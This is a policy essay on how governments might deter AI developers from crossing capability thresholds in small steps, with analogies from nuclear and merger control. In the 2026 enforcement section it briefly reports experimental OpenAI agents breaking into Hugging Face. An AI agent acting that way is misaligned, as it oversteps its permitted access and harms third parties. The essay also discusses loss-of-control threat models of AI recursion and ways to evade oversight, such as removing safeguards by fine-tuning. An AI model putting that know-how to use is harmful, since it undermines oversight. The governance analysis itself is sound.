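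*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that using more compute to produce answers could lift a model trained below a threshold to the level of those above it, but adds that many of the techniques reach a plateau. A GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the usual compute might have no good use for most of it. Engineers can raise the plateau, but this takes substantial research, so amateurs can't readily use this loophole.

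Developers might also avoid notice by spreading a training run across hardware in different places. To address this, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) recommends that governments register clusters above a certain speed or memory. Registration would help officials detect a run, but not judge how capable the resulting model was.

Ansari concludes that compute thresholds remain useful as a pre-screen but cannot be a whole regulatory regime. That seems right, because a regulator can count operations before a model exists and so know which models to test.

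### Tests of dangerous capability

A test measures something much closer to what the deterrer fears, but it is still a stand-in. The officials in the hospital example used 100 intrusion tasks because they could not let a model attack a real hospital, and the limit they chose on that scale was arbitrary. The developer sees the score first, and outside testers see scores only for the models that the developer lets them examine.

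A score also depends on how many tries the testers allow. Suppose a model succeeds at a particular break-in 5 per cent of the time (an invented figure). A tester who runs it once will probably record a failure, but a criminal who makes 20 independent attempts has a 64 per cent chance of getting in. If the price of an attempt with the same success rate falls 13-fold a year, a criminal who can afford one attempt today can afford 169 in two years and will almost certainly get in. Every model on the market might still score 5 per cent, far below any limit a government would consider.

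The calculation exaggerates the change because real attempts aren't independent. A model often fails for the same reason each time, and a hospital may notice 169 attempts to get in. But a capability threshold that doesn't account for the number of attempts has a gap that widens as AI gets cheaper and people can afford more attempts.

Tools add to the gap. Ansari describes how a model with modest ability on its own can become a powerful agent when a programmer gives it memory, software tools and a loop that lets it keep working. The capability comes as much from this scaffolding as from the model. A developer can release a model that passes every test, and someone else can build the scaffolding a year later, so the deterrer would have to decide which of them took the step.

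People would notice the first time a model carried out a whole attack without help, but that event does not mark a clear threshold because it depends partly on chance. A model that succeeds in 5 per cent of runs has only a 40 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten, so two honest laboratories could test the same model and disagree about whether it had reached the line. Anthropic had a similar difficulty when its biology tests gave ambiguous results.

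Even so, a test threshold has one advantage over a compute threshold: test scores rise when developers find a better algorithm, so the threshold still loosely reflects the danger. Testers can strengthen that connection and make the measurement less noisy, whereas counting operations more accurately would not make a compute threshold reflect the risk any better.

### Intelligence recursion

Intelligence recursion, in which AI systems build their own successors without human help, ought to have a natural threshold, because a research team with no people differs in kind from a team with a few. But companies approach that threshold through a long period in which AI does more and more of the work. The MAIM proposal treats recursion as grounds for sabotage, though its critics dispute this.

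Google DeepMind published measurements of this period in October 2026. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but that humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and the company reported no significant speed-up. An official who measured how much of the code AI wrote would conclude that DeepMind was most of the way to recursion. One who measured human steering would put it about an eighth of the way there, and one who measured the pace of progress would see no significant movement towards it.

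The company's own account then shifted. In an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, November 2026). Either something changed within two months or the answer depends on how the question is asked.

The pace of progress is probably the measure that matters most, and it may give the latest warning. Suppose that people's share of the work takes up half of a research project's time and AI does the rest instantly. The project can then run at most twice as fast. If people's share falls to a tenth, the limit is tenfold, and at a hundredth it is a hundredfold. Most of the possible acceleration therefore comes in the last few points of automation, after a long series of milestones that seemed to change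 little. Officials would have had years to get used to ignoring them. (DeepMind's 88 per cent doesn't fit into this sum, because it counts changes and not hours. Scarce chips could also hold research back whoever is doing it.)

A deterrer who wants to act sooner has to choose a milestone along the way. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked 25 researchers from leading companies, universities and elsewhere about this in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, the interview study behind the earlier worry about premature red lines. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the researchers were split on whether red lines were a good idea.

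A forecasting researcher gave the best reason to doubt concrete red lines: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger that prompted it. The milestones that interviewees proposed illustrate this. Some mentioned success in mathematics competitions, and a version of OpenAI's GPT-5 won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad that same summer. A government that had made this its red line would have had to punish the company for a competition result. Others suggested projects that would take a person 40 hours, or a model able to write 10,000 correct lines of code. These are better signs of research ability, but they still don't show that people are no longer involved in the research.

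In *Red Lines and Green Lights*, Lebovic (2016) found a similar habit in nuclear policy. He argued that American and allied officials preferred tangible indicators, such as what a suspect programme possessed, and paid too little attention to the goals that gave those indicators their meaning.

Vague wording avoids the drift but makes the threshold imprecise again. Field and colleagues quote a declaration by scientists at a meeting in Beijing that no AI system should "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval". A company could comply by having an employee click "approve" on changes they no longer read, but a strict reader might apply the ban to the automatic optimisation that every AI project already uses.

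The study is a limited guide to opinion. Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, the sample was not random, and the interviews took place more than a year ago, when AI agents could do much less. These limits weaken the headcounts but hardly affect the argument about concrete lines, which anyone can check against DeepMind's figures.

Outsiders may not see developers approaching recursion. Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected them to release such models to the public. Keeping them in-house would deny competitors the same help and save scarce computing power. A rule triggered by release would then never apply. Some interviewees doubted that secrecy would last, since employees change jobs and companies like to boast.

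The Soviet atomic bomb was easier to recognise than superintelligence is likely to be. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters after the first Soviet test. Even then, some senior American officials refused to believe the Soviets had the bomb until they saw more evidence. The essay predicts that there will be no equivalent of the filters for superintelligence, and that recognition will come slowly and in stages.

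Regulators have at least begun to watch the automation of AI research. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the EU's AI Office included it in a November review of technical developments for its advisory forum. The office will depend largely on companies to disclose the most informative figures, such as how often a human has to step in.

### Releasing open weights

An open release has a natural break that the other thresholds lack. Either anyone can download a model's trained parameters or they can't, and everybody can see which is true. A developer can't probe the line by publishing a tenth of the parameters, because a tenth of a model is useless. The line also marks a real change, because nobody can undo an open release.

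Copies of a trained model are also easy to run and move. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, according to *The Closing Window*, but a cluster of a few chips can run it. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

Schelling thought that armies could observe a rule of "no gas" more easily than one of "some gas", because "some" raises the questions of how much, where and by whom. "No open weights" would be just as simple, but developers have been releasing open-weight models for years, and hardly anyone wants to ban all of them. The realistic rule is "no open weights above a certain capability", which needs a test and a numerical cutoff, and so has the same weaknesses as other rules that rely on tests.

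Open developers can then also advance by degrees. Each release is a sharp, visible event, but it may be only a little stronger than the last, and ten open releases would take the hospital officials from 20 to 60 just as ten closed ones would.

Capabilities also spread even when the company that first achieved them doesn't release its model. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics chip trail the leading models by a year or less. A rule against publishing weights would therefore delay the spread by about a year if it bound the leading companies but not the developers behind them.

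The leaders' own products can help the followers catch up through distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's answers. One researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies to hold back their best models partly for this reason. Selling access thus transfers some of a model's ability, a few million answers at a time, without any single sale looking like a release.

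Changes that users make after a model's release complicate the developer's responsibility. Ansari finds that fine-tuning can remove a model's built-in safeguards and is cheap enough for many users to do. A deterrer that judges the model as published will miss what users later turn it into. If it instead judges the worst version anyone could make, it is relying on a forecast that the developer can reasonably dispute.

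A foreign government that wants to be sure nobody has a dangerous model must act before training finishes, when there is no model to test and it has little evidence except compute. *The Closing Window* argues that once a developer has trained such a model and others know it exists, the developer's government may be unable to prove to them that every copy is gone, even if it is. A home regulator, by contrast, can send inspectors and treat publication as the moment that matters.

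## Must a deterrer punish small steps to hold a threshold?

Developers can cross most AI thresholds gradually, and a single small step is rarely worth punishing for its own sake. A deterrer that wants to hold its line can punish every step, punish only large breaches, punish a few steps at random, or make the steps harder to take.

### Punishing every step

The case for punishing every small step rests on precedent. Schelling argued in *The Art of Commitment* that a government that backs out of one commitment discredits others it still wants people to believe. He illustrated this with the story of Saguntum, a Spanish ally that Rome declined to defend and Hannibal destroyed. When the Romans later asked the Volciani, another people in Spain, to side with them against Carthage, an elder advised them to look for allies in some place that had never heard of Saguntum.

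A deterrer would rarely have to punish small steps if everyone believed it would punish every one. In Schelling's extreme example, if Soviet leaders had expected a general war over any breach of a code of etiquette, the United States could have published whatever code it liked. But nobody would have believed the threat, because the other side expects a government to reconsider and grant what Schelling's children called "one more chance".

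People do believe threats of small penalties that are easy to impose. Cities punish trivial parking offences because a warden can write a ticket in a minute and few drivers contest it. An AI regulator could try the same with a fixed fine, but it would have trouble measuring the offence. The hospital test is so noisy that, if officials fined every release that beat the leading model's score, a developer whose model was exactly as capable as the leading one would pay nearly half the time by chance.

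Punishing every small step can also remove the reason to stop. Schelling admitted that he sometimes relied on a vague threat of his own anger with his children, which lost its force when one of them pointed out that "Daddy's mad already". If a developer pays the same fine for a model slightly over the line as for one far over it, it may as well release the stronger model. Penalties for small steps therefore have to be small, but a fine smaller than the profit from the step won't deter it.

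In *Salami Tactics*, Maass advises governments to work out which series of small losses would end up threatening a core interest and to resist those from the start, rather than resist every loss. He points to the United States, whose interest in free trade on the Mississippi grew into control of New Orleans, then the annexation of Florida, and eventually the expulsion of Spain from Cuba. But a deterrer has to make this judgement early, when it has the least evidence.

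### Saving punishment for large breaches

Schelling observed that even people who jealously guard their rights will overlook a minor transgression because litigation is expensive. A large breach is easier to prove, and judges and voters are more likely to support punishing it. A deterrer that waits for a large breach also leaves developers free to make the modest improvements their customers want.

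A threat that prevents large breaches may not prevent small ones. Altman warns that a state can credibly deter an outright invasion without credibly deterring a fait accompli. Colas complains that American policy often mistakenly concentrates on invasions.

If the hospital officials punished only a release that beat the best earlier score by more than ten tasks, none of the ten releases would be an offence. A developer with a model that is 12 tasks better could also comply by releasing three versions a few months apart. This would at least give hospitals time to repair their defences between versions.

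Saving punishment for large breaches works best when the line marks a natural break, such as a nuclear test. Even then, the other side may cross it. Altman and Powers (2022), in *When Redlines Fail*, note that an adversary can ignore a public red line, though they don't think governments should stop drawing them.

### Punishing steps at random

Schelling suggested a less demanding alternative to a reliable tripwire (meaning a device or force that an intruder cannot avoid setting off). He wrote that, in the long run, "an occasional booby trap placed at random" may serve much the same purpose.

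Suppose a developer gains 2 from a step that costs it 1, and the penalty is 20. The penalty doesn't undo the step, so the developer keeps its gain either way. If q is the chance of punishment, the step is worth taking when

2 − 1 > 20q

Any chance of punishment above 5 per cent therefore deters the developer. This is Maass's condition for the challenger, with v (the chance that retaliation reverses the step) set to zero. In general, the chance of punishment must exceed the developer's net gain divided by the penalty, so a deterrer can punish less often if it punishes more heavily. The table assumes that ten developers each have a net gain of 1 and that each punishment reduces the deterrer's payoff by 3, as before.

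| Penalty | Chance of punishment needed | Expected punishments if all ten take the step anyway | Deterrer's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 5 | 15 |
| 5 | 20% | 2 | 6 |
| 20 | 5% | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Punishing all ten would lose the deterrer 30. On these figures, it should set an enormous penalty and hardly ever impose it, but there are good reasons not to go that far. Nagin's review of research on crime, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), concluded that the likelihood of arrest deters much better than the severity of the sentence. If executives resemble other offenders in this respect, a 20 per cent chance of losing 5 will restrain more of them than a 5 per cent chance of losing 20. The expected loss is 1 in both cases, but the first requires the deterrer to punish four times as often.

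Threats of very heavy penalties are also hard to believe. Schelling gives the example of a tank facing rioters, where the threat to fire its machine guns is too drastic to be credible. A mildly electrified bumper protects the tank better because it is less drastic and works automatically.

Laws cap penalties too. The European Union's maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or €1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of €50 billion. A 5 per cent chance of paying that fine deters only steps that would earn the company less than €75 million, and a leading model can earn far more. Restricting a model's access to the European market might hurt the company more than the fine.

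The required chance of punishment also depends on how much the developer hopes to gain from later steps. If the developer in the example expects another 1.8 from them, as each of the hospital developers did, the chance has to exceed 14 per cent. To deter a lone challenger hoping for ten slices worth 2 each, it has to exceed 95 per cent, so punishment would be almost certain. Occasional punishment therefore works better against many developers who each hope for modest gains than against one rival who hopes for large ones.

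All of this assumes that the developer believes the odds of punishment. Once the model is released, the deterrer loses 3 by punishing the developer and recovers nothing. Unless it cares about the example it sets, it will prefer to let this step and the next one pass. A developer that foresees this will put the chance of punishment at zero.

Claiming that the response is automatic does not solve the problem. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to defend its position in Berlin, "Our rockets will fly automatically". Schelling remarked that Khrushchev may not have had such rockets at the time. Schelling thought that a deterrer had to get itself into a position where it could not fail to react.

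The draw must therefore bind the deterrer before any developer takes a step. A legislature could order its regulator to pick releases using the numbers of a public lottery, test each one, and collect a fixed fine from any developer whose model was over the limit. The regulator must have no power to waive or reduce the fine, since accepting a token sum would in effect let the developer off. Legislators could still repeal the law when the lottery picked a popular company, but they would have to do so in public.

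Choosing companies at random for testing would be fairer than choosing them at random for punishment. If ten companies break a rule and a lottery decides which one is punished, the other nine go free by luck, and a court might well object. Random tax audits don't have this problem, because everyone whose audit reveals an offence is punished.

Random testing would also produce better evidence. A regulator that can do 25 runs of the hospital test could run it once on each of 25 releases and learn little about any of them, or use all 25 runs on one release chosen at random and get a reliable score. Each release would then have a 4 per cent chance of being tested carefully, just short of the 5 per cent needed in the example. If careful tests caught only half of the breaches, the regulator would have to test more than one release in ten.

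Developers also need to see that the draws take place. If each of ten developers breaks the rule once a year and faces a 6 per cent chance of punishment, there is a 54 per cent chance that no one will be punished in a given year. Unless the regulator publishes every draw and its result, developers could think it is being lenient when they have only been lucky.

The booby trap now looks most dangerous between states, which is where Schelling suggested using it. A government whose data centre is attacked cannot tell a random penalty from the start of a war.

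### Making steps harder to take

A deterrer can also try to make small steps difficult or conspicuous, so that it relies less on its willingness to punish them afterwards. Maass and Altman both recommend versions of this approach for defending territory, but they disagree about how much force it takes.

Maass prefers denial and advises governments to fortify important places, watch them closely, and lengthen the time an intruder needs to establish control. He cites NATO's 2016 decision to send battalions to Poland and the Baltic states, and thinks such forces do the most good if they can defend the ground. Altman recommends concentrating on deterrence and reversal instead of defence, and thinks tripwires are often the best tool. A small garrison can't stop an invasion, but an invader can't take the place without attacking its soldiers, as was true of West Berlin during the Cold War.

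Maass and Altman disagree about what happens after the attack. Maass worries that if a garrison is too weak to defend itself, its government must still decide whether to fight and may not want to. Altman worries that deploying the troops may itself provoke the other side, that allied troops may not be enough, and that American troops may not be worth the risk.

Either approach makes the step more burdensome for the challenger. A hospital developer that expects no punishment stands to gain 2 now and 1.8 later, so a measure that raised the burden of its release above 3.8 would stop it without any prosecution. To stop a lone challenger who hopes for all ten slices, the burden would have to exceed 20.

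A legal duty can serve as a tripwire for AI. Suppose a law forbids the release of any large model until the regulator has tested and certified it. A developer can still raise its models' scores by four tasks at a time, but if it releases a model without the test, it breaks the law. The regulator can punish that clear offence without arguing over whether four tasks matter. It will still have to decide which scores are grounds for refusing a certificate.

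Denial for AI mostly means controlling computing power. MIRI wants governments to draw their lines early, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which are easier to monitor than a model's abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues propose licences that record who buys each high-end chip, and chips that check their own location and shut down unless they are regularly reauthorised. A developer that never gets the chips can't take the step, even if it doubts that the government would punish it.

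Suppliers also have power after a fait accompli. In 1945 French troops occupied the Aosta Valley in northern Italy against Allied plans, and announced that they would treat any attempt to remove them as a hostile act. Rather than send soldiers, President Truman told Charles de Gaulle that the French army would receive no more American supplies until it withdrew. Schelling reports that this "brought results".

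Denial has to be paid for every year, whereas a threat costs nothing if everybody believes it. Chip licences would burden thousands of lawful buyers to stop a few dangerous projects. Maass concedes that salami tactics usually target interests the defender doesn't value enough to fortify. Chip controls, like compute thresholds, weaken as algorithms improve.

### The argument over sabotage

Rival states have a harder version of the problem, because no court can settle their disputes and any punishment might start a war. The best-known answer is MAIM, a proposal for deterrence by mutual sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state that falls far behind in AI has reason to fear for its survival, because the leader could use its AI to dominate everyone else or could lose control of it. Under MAIM, states threaten to stop a project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear powers threaten to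 strike back after an attack.

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes above all to deter intelligence recursion. It describes an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, copied 10,000 times. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. A small lead could then become very large. A country that started three months before its rival would make what would once have taken 30 months of progress before the rival began.

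The paper argues that rivals in this standoff should agree on how responses would escalate, so that neither side mistakes a limited act for the start of a war. It also recommends that companies build data centres far from cities, and that inspectors check which projects are dangerous and which merely serve customers.

MIRI objects that a state could approach recursion in small steps, and it also explains why an earlier line would be hard to draw. A model that is better at programming is usually better at AI research too, so a line drawn early enough to be safe would cover ordinary commercial products. MAIM is also circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade a rival to accept inspections, but without inspections a state can't tell when to carry out the threat.

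Oscar Delaney of IAPS adds that the United States could slowly expand its computing capacity and the size of its training runs, so that China never sees a sudden change that calls for a response. He personally estimates a chance of about 70 per cent that China comes to expect near-total disempowerment. If it does, he estimates a 60 per cent chance that it delays American AI by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60 per cent chance that the United States backs down. Multiplied together, these give MAIM about a 25 per cent chance of working as described. The lack of clear red lines is only one of his doubts.

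Hendrycks and Khoja answer that they have named a line, since a huge fleet of AIs building the next generation without human help would clearly justify sabotage. They also deny that deterrence needs exact lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not specified how destructive, and no rival has tested the threshold by taking down the power grid. Laws likewise use vague words such as "reasonable" and still restrain people. If talks fail, early, limited sabotage can show a rival where the line is. A comment beneath Wildeford's critique, apparently by one of the MAIM paper's authors, says that governments could also revise their red lines through regular talks.

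The power grid is a weaker example than it seems. In February 2024 the American cybersecurity agency CISA reported that Chinese state hackers had kept access to the networks of some American infrastructure operators for at least five years, apparently to prepare for disruptive attacks in a crisis. Ambiguity may have deterred an attack on the grid without deterring the preparations for one, which is roughly what one would expect of salami tactics.

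The comparison with law has a similar problem. The word "reasonable" can restrain a company because judges apply it to one case after another and publish their decisions. Two rival states have no judge, so the closest thing they have to case law is the record of steps that each has let pass.

Ambiguity also differs from a binding lottery, although both leave the other side uncertain. A lottery's result settles whether the deterrer punishes a step, but a deliberately vague threat leaves the deterrer to decide after the step has happened, when its reasons to do nothing are strongest.

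Hendrycks and Khoja's argument is stronger for graduated responses. A mild response does the deterrer little harm, so it can be worthwhile against a step that would never justify an air strike. Suppose the response harms the deterrer by 0.5 units and has a 5 per cent chance of stopping the rival. If the deterrer expects to lose 20 units in all, the response saves 1 unit on average, which is more than the harm it does. If the deterrer expects to lose only a single slice worth 2 units, the response saves 0.1 units on average and isn't worthwhile.

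Mild sabotage may only slow the rival down, which falls short of holding a threshold. The MIRI essay describes exercises its author took part in, where players acting as the United States and China covertly sabotaged each other's projects. Both sides commonly carried on, only more slowly, though he warns that this is a small sample. Hendrycks and Khoja would still count slowing the rival as a partial success, because a rival that has to protect its data centres has less money for research.

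In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, a researcher at the American think tank RAND, also starts from gradual progress but draws the opposite conclusion from MIRI's. He expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps", unevenly across fields. No single moment would then let one country dominate the rest, so states would not need a red line backed by sabotage. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, and keep investing so that neither falls far behind. Above all, he wants them to protect their societies against AI-enabled attacks. In the hospital example, this would mean spending the money on better defences, which help no matter which developer's model the criminals use.

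MIRI and Mazarr disagree about whether the small steps add up to something a state can't tolerate. Mazarr's plan relies on rivals staying close together, but a lead can widen gradually. If recursion multiplied a three-month lead by ten, the country behind would not be much reassured that no single step had been dramatic. Mazarr concedes that a single profound threshold on the way to superintelligence could change his assessment. Better defences would be useful whichever of them is right.

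### Does punishing one developer restrain the others?

In the hospital example, fining one developer is worthwhile only if it prevents more than about 9 per cent of the later steps that the other nine would take. Nobody has measured this spillover among AI developers, but researchers have measured something similar among polluters, employers and gangs.

*Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005), a study of water pollution by American paper mills, found that an additional fine cut violations across the state by about two-thirds in the following year. Almost all of the effect came from the regulator's reputation among mills in general. Non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect.

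Publicity can have a similar effect. In 2009 the American workplace safety agency OSHA began issuing press releases about employers with large penalties, meaning those above a set cutoff. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) compared cases just above and just below the cutoff and found that other workplaces improved their compliance after a press release. OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to get the same improvement.

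The closest study from research on crime was in Boston, where the authorities warned particular gangs that shootings would bring concentrated enforcement against the whole group. Braga, Apel and Welsh (2013), in *The Spillover Effects of Focused Deterrence on Gang Violence*, examined gangs that the programme had not targeted but that had social ties to targeted gangs. Shootings involving these gangs fell by 24 per cent relative to comparable gangs.

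These effects are well above 9 per cent, but they probably overstate what an AI regulator could achieve. The paper mills had numerical limits in their permits, so a manager who read about a fine knew what to avoid. If a regulator fined one AI company under a phrase like "substantially easier", nine others could each decide that the punished model was different from theirs. The effect of a fine may also fade. If the developers' later steps are spread evenly over three years, and a fine prevents two-thirds of those in the first year and none after that, the spillover is about 22 per cent. That is still enough in the example, but only just enough for an open-weight release, which needed 19 per cent.

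A national regulator also can't deter companies beyond its reach. If four of the other nine developers are abroad and ignore the fine, it has to prevent about 16 per cent of the steps by the remaining five to prevent as many in total.

Evidence about states is more divided. In *Calculating Credibility*, Press (2005) examined crises from the 1930s and the Cold War and found that leaders judged an opponent's threats by its present power and interests, and gave little weight to whether it had kept earlier promises. But *Revisiting Reputation*, a statistical study by Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), found that states that had backed down were more likely to face later challenges. Even if that is right, sabotaging one country's AI project might not restrain the others enough. If the deterrer lost 15 by retaliating, as it easily might against a nuclear power, the spillover needed in the ten-developer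 example would be 83 per cent. Nothing in the research on mills, employers or gangs suggests an effect that large and lasting.

### What drew enforcement in 2026

American authorities acted against AI companies several times in 2026, mostly after something had visibly gone wrong. The main exception was Florida's lawsuit of 1 June against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, which claimed that they had ignored safety warnings and concealed the risks of ChatGPT, including risks to children (Fortune, 2026). Even that case concerned alleged harm from a product that millions of people already used.

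In July, experimental OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, 15 states demanded an explanation. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) followed with a subpoena on 24 August.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested its models in a flawed way and without proper oversight (Wells, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, Wall Street Journal, 2026). It also calls the company a public nuisance and accuses it of making deceptive safety claims (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

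The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, began its own investigation that summer. CBS News (October 2026), in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, reported that the agency had demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios (October 2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reported that it also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month. The agency is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices, a power that doesn't depend on any limit on what a model can do.

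An incident makes punishment easier because it provides a victim, evidence and public anger, which reduce what the deterrer loses by retaliating. It can also make earlier small failures count against a company. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents and blamed OpenAI's culture for it. A prosecutor can use such a list to show a pattern at one company, but that would be harder if the 80 incidents were spread evenly across ten companies. If officials wait for visible incidents before they punish, companies have a reason to hide them.

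Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reported that four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI on 12 November, asking a judge to stop all five from developing or deploying new models. The groups also want to bar AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable ones, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). Because an order would bind all five companies, it would not need to deter any of them by example. But it would not bind Moonshot or the other developers outside the case. The plaintiffs' argument also relies partly on past cyberattacks by AI systems.

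Anthropic paused general releases two weeks after California sued OpenAI. That would fit a spillover from one company's punishment to another, but the timing alone isn't enough to tell whether California's suit influenced the pause. Anthropic was itself a defendant in the non-profits' suit, the FTC had already demanded testimony from its executives, and the company gave safety and security as its reasons.

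## What happened when governments policed small steps in nuclear and merger control?

Iran was a single challenger that raised the purity of its uranium in stages that inspectors could measure. American merger law, by contrast, deals with thousands of companies that buy competitors for their own reasons. Congress strengthened the law in 1950 so that the government could stop market concentration early.

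### Iran's climb from 3.67 to 60 per cent

Under its 2015 agreement with six world powers, Iran promised not to enrich uranium above 3.67 per cent for 15 years and to hold no more than 300 kilograms of the enriched gas. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, checked compliance. The United States Institute of Peace timeline *Iran's Nuclear Challenges and the IAEA* shows how the parties first handled small breaches. In early 2016 Iran held 130.9 tonnes of heavy water, which some reactors use, against a limit of 130. It shipped 20 tonnes abroad, and nobody punished it. That November it exceeded the limit by 0.1 tonnes and again planned to export the surplus.

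President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018 and restored sanctions, although inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. A year later, President Hassan Rouhani gave the remaining parties 60 days to deliver the promised economic relief. They did not, and in July 2019 Iran exceeded the stockpile limit and, a week later, the enrichment limit.

| Date | Highest level | Share of the work towards 90% already done | Response |
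|---|---|---|---|
| January 2016 | 3.67% (the agreed limit) | 64% | The other parties lifted sanctions |
| July 2019 | 4.5% | 69% | European governments expressed regret; the United States kept up its sanctions |
| January 2021 | 20% | 90% | Talks on reviving the agreement began in April |
| April 2021 | 60% | 98% | European protests, then formal censure from June 2022 |

Weapons usually need uranium enriched to about 90 per cent. The third column applies the standard formula for enrichment work and assumes that the waste keeps 0.3 per cent uranium-235. Enrichment removes the heavier isotope, uranium-238, and most of that goes in the early stages. The rise from 20 to 60 per cent alarmed diplomats more than the permitted 3.67 per cent did, but it takes only about 8 per cent of the work needed to reach 90 per cent, while reaching 3.67 per cent takes about 64 per cent. The stockpile limit therefore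 mattered a great deal. Three hundred kilograms of uranium hexafluoride gas at 3.67 per cent holds about 7.4 kilograms of uranium-235, roughly half of what a bomb needs by one common estimate.

Iran's first step past the 3.67 per cent enrichment limit was a weak case for punishment. *With Further Nuclear Moves, Iran Seeks to Leverage Promised Sanctions Relief*, written that week by the Arms Control Association, an American non-profit, reported little immediate danger and called Iran's moves "a calibrated effort" to obtain the promised relief. The remaining parties to the agreement had a heavy penalty available. Any of them could start a process that would restore the old UN sanctions in about 65 days unless the Security Council voted otherwise, and a single veto could block that vote. This was close to the automatic response that Schelling recommended, but a party still had to start it, and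 doing so would have destroyed the agreement over less than one percentage point of enrichment. Britain, France and Germany used the process in 2025, shortly before their right to do so expired.

Meanwhile Iran started using advanced centrifuges and resumed enrichment at its underground plant at Fordow. By November 2020 its stockpile was about 12 times the limit. The time it would need to make enough material for one bomb had fallen from a year to three or four months.

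### Did weak responses invite the next step?

*Blocking the Breakout* (Noronha, 2024), written for JINSA, an American think tank that favours close military ties with Israel, argues that Iran deliberately advanced its enrichment slowly to gain bargaining power without provoking painful consequences. It distinguishes enriching uranium to a higher purity from accumulating more at the same purity. Starting to enrich to 90 per cent risked an attack, while accumulating more at 60 per cent would probably cause only "consternation".

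Iran's behaviour after April 2021 fits this description. It declared no enrichment above 60 per cent, and the IAEA closed its inquiry into uranium particles enriched to 83.7 per cent. But by September 2022 Iran had enough 60 per cent uranium for one bomb, if enriched further, and by late 2023 it had enough for three. In September 2023 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, complained of "a certain routinization" among member states and said that the issues were as valid as ever.

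Impunity probably does not explain all of Iran's climb, because several of its largest steps came right after somebody had hurt or rebuked it.

- Days after the assassination of the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in late 2020, parliament passed a law demanding more enrichment, according to USIP. Enrichment to 20 per cent followed in January.
- In April 2021 an explosion damaged the enrichment plant at Natanz, an attack that Associated Press (2021) reported was widely suspected to be Israel's work. Iran began enriching towards 60 per cent within a week, and IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) confirmed it on 17 April.
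- When the IAEA's board censured Iran in June 2022, Iran removed 27 monitoring cameras. The board passed another censure that November, and Iran produced 60 per cent uranium at Fordow the same month, as a timeline by FDD, the hawkish Foundation for Defense of Democracies, records.

Outsiders cannot easily rule out that Iran had already planned these steps and used each attack or censure as an excuse. Still, the penalties were badly matched to the steps. Iran could not tell from the sabotage which level of enrichment would have spared it, and a censure did it little harm. American sanctions were already severe before Iran took its first step, so Washington had few further penalties short of force.

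Rewards had some effect too. Iran made more than 50 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent in the first half of 2023, but only 7.5 kilograms between June and August. Noronha says Iran traded this slowdown for sanctions waivers worth billions of dollars. By December it was making about nine kilograms a month again.

There is decent evidence that Iran exploited the room it had to act without triggering the threatened response, but much less that punishing its first step would have prevented the rest, since Iran took that step after the United States had punished it for complying.

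### Lines that moved

Israel and the United States never agreed on a red line, and each changed its own. At the United Nations in 2012, the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, drew the line at enough medium-enriched uranium for one bomb. President Obama would say only that Iran must not get a nuclear weapon. Hymans and Gratias defended Obama's version, arguing that Iran was very unlikely to build an arsenal without first testing a bomb, which would give warning. Lebovic answered that Iran could hide and disperse its material before any test, leaving an attacker with many more targets.

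Iran stayed below Netanyahu's 2012 line until the 2015 agreement, then far exceeded it after the agreement collapsed. By May 2024, according to Noronha's figures, Iran had enough 20 per cent uranium for about five bombs, in addition to its 60 per cent stock. Israel did not strike when Iran crossed the line, and Israeli officials had begun describing another one.

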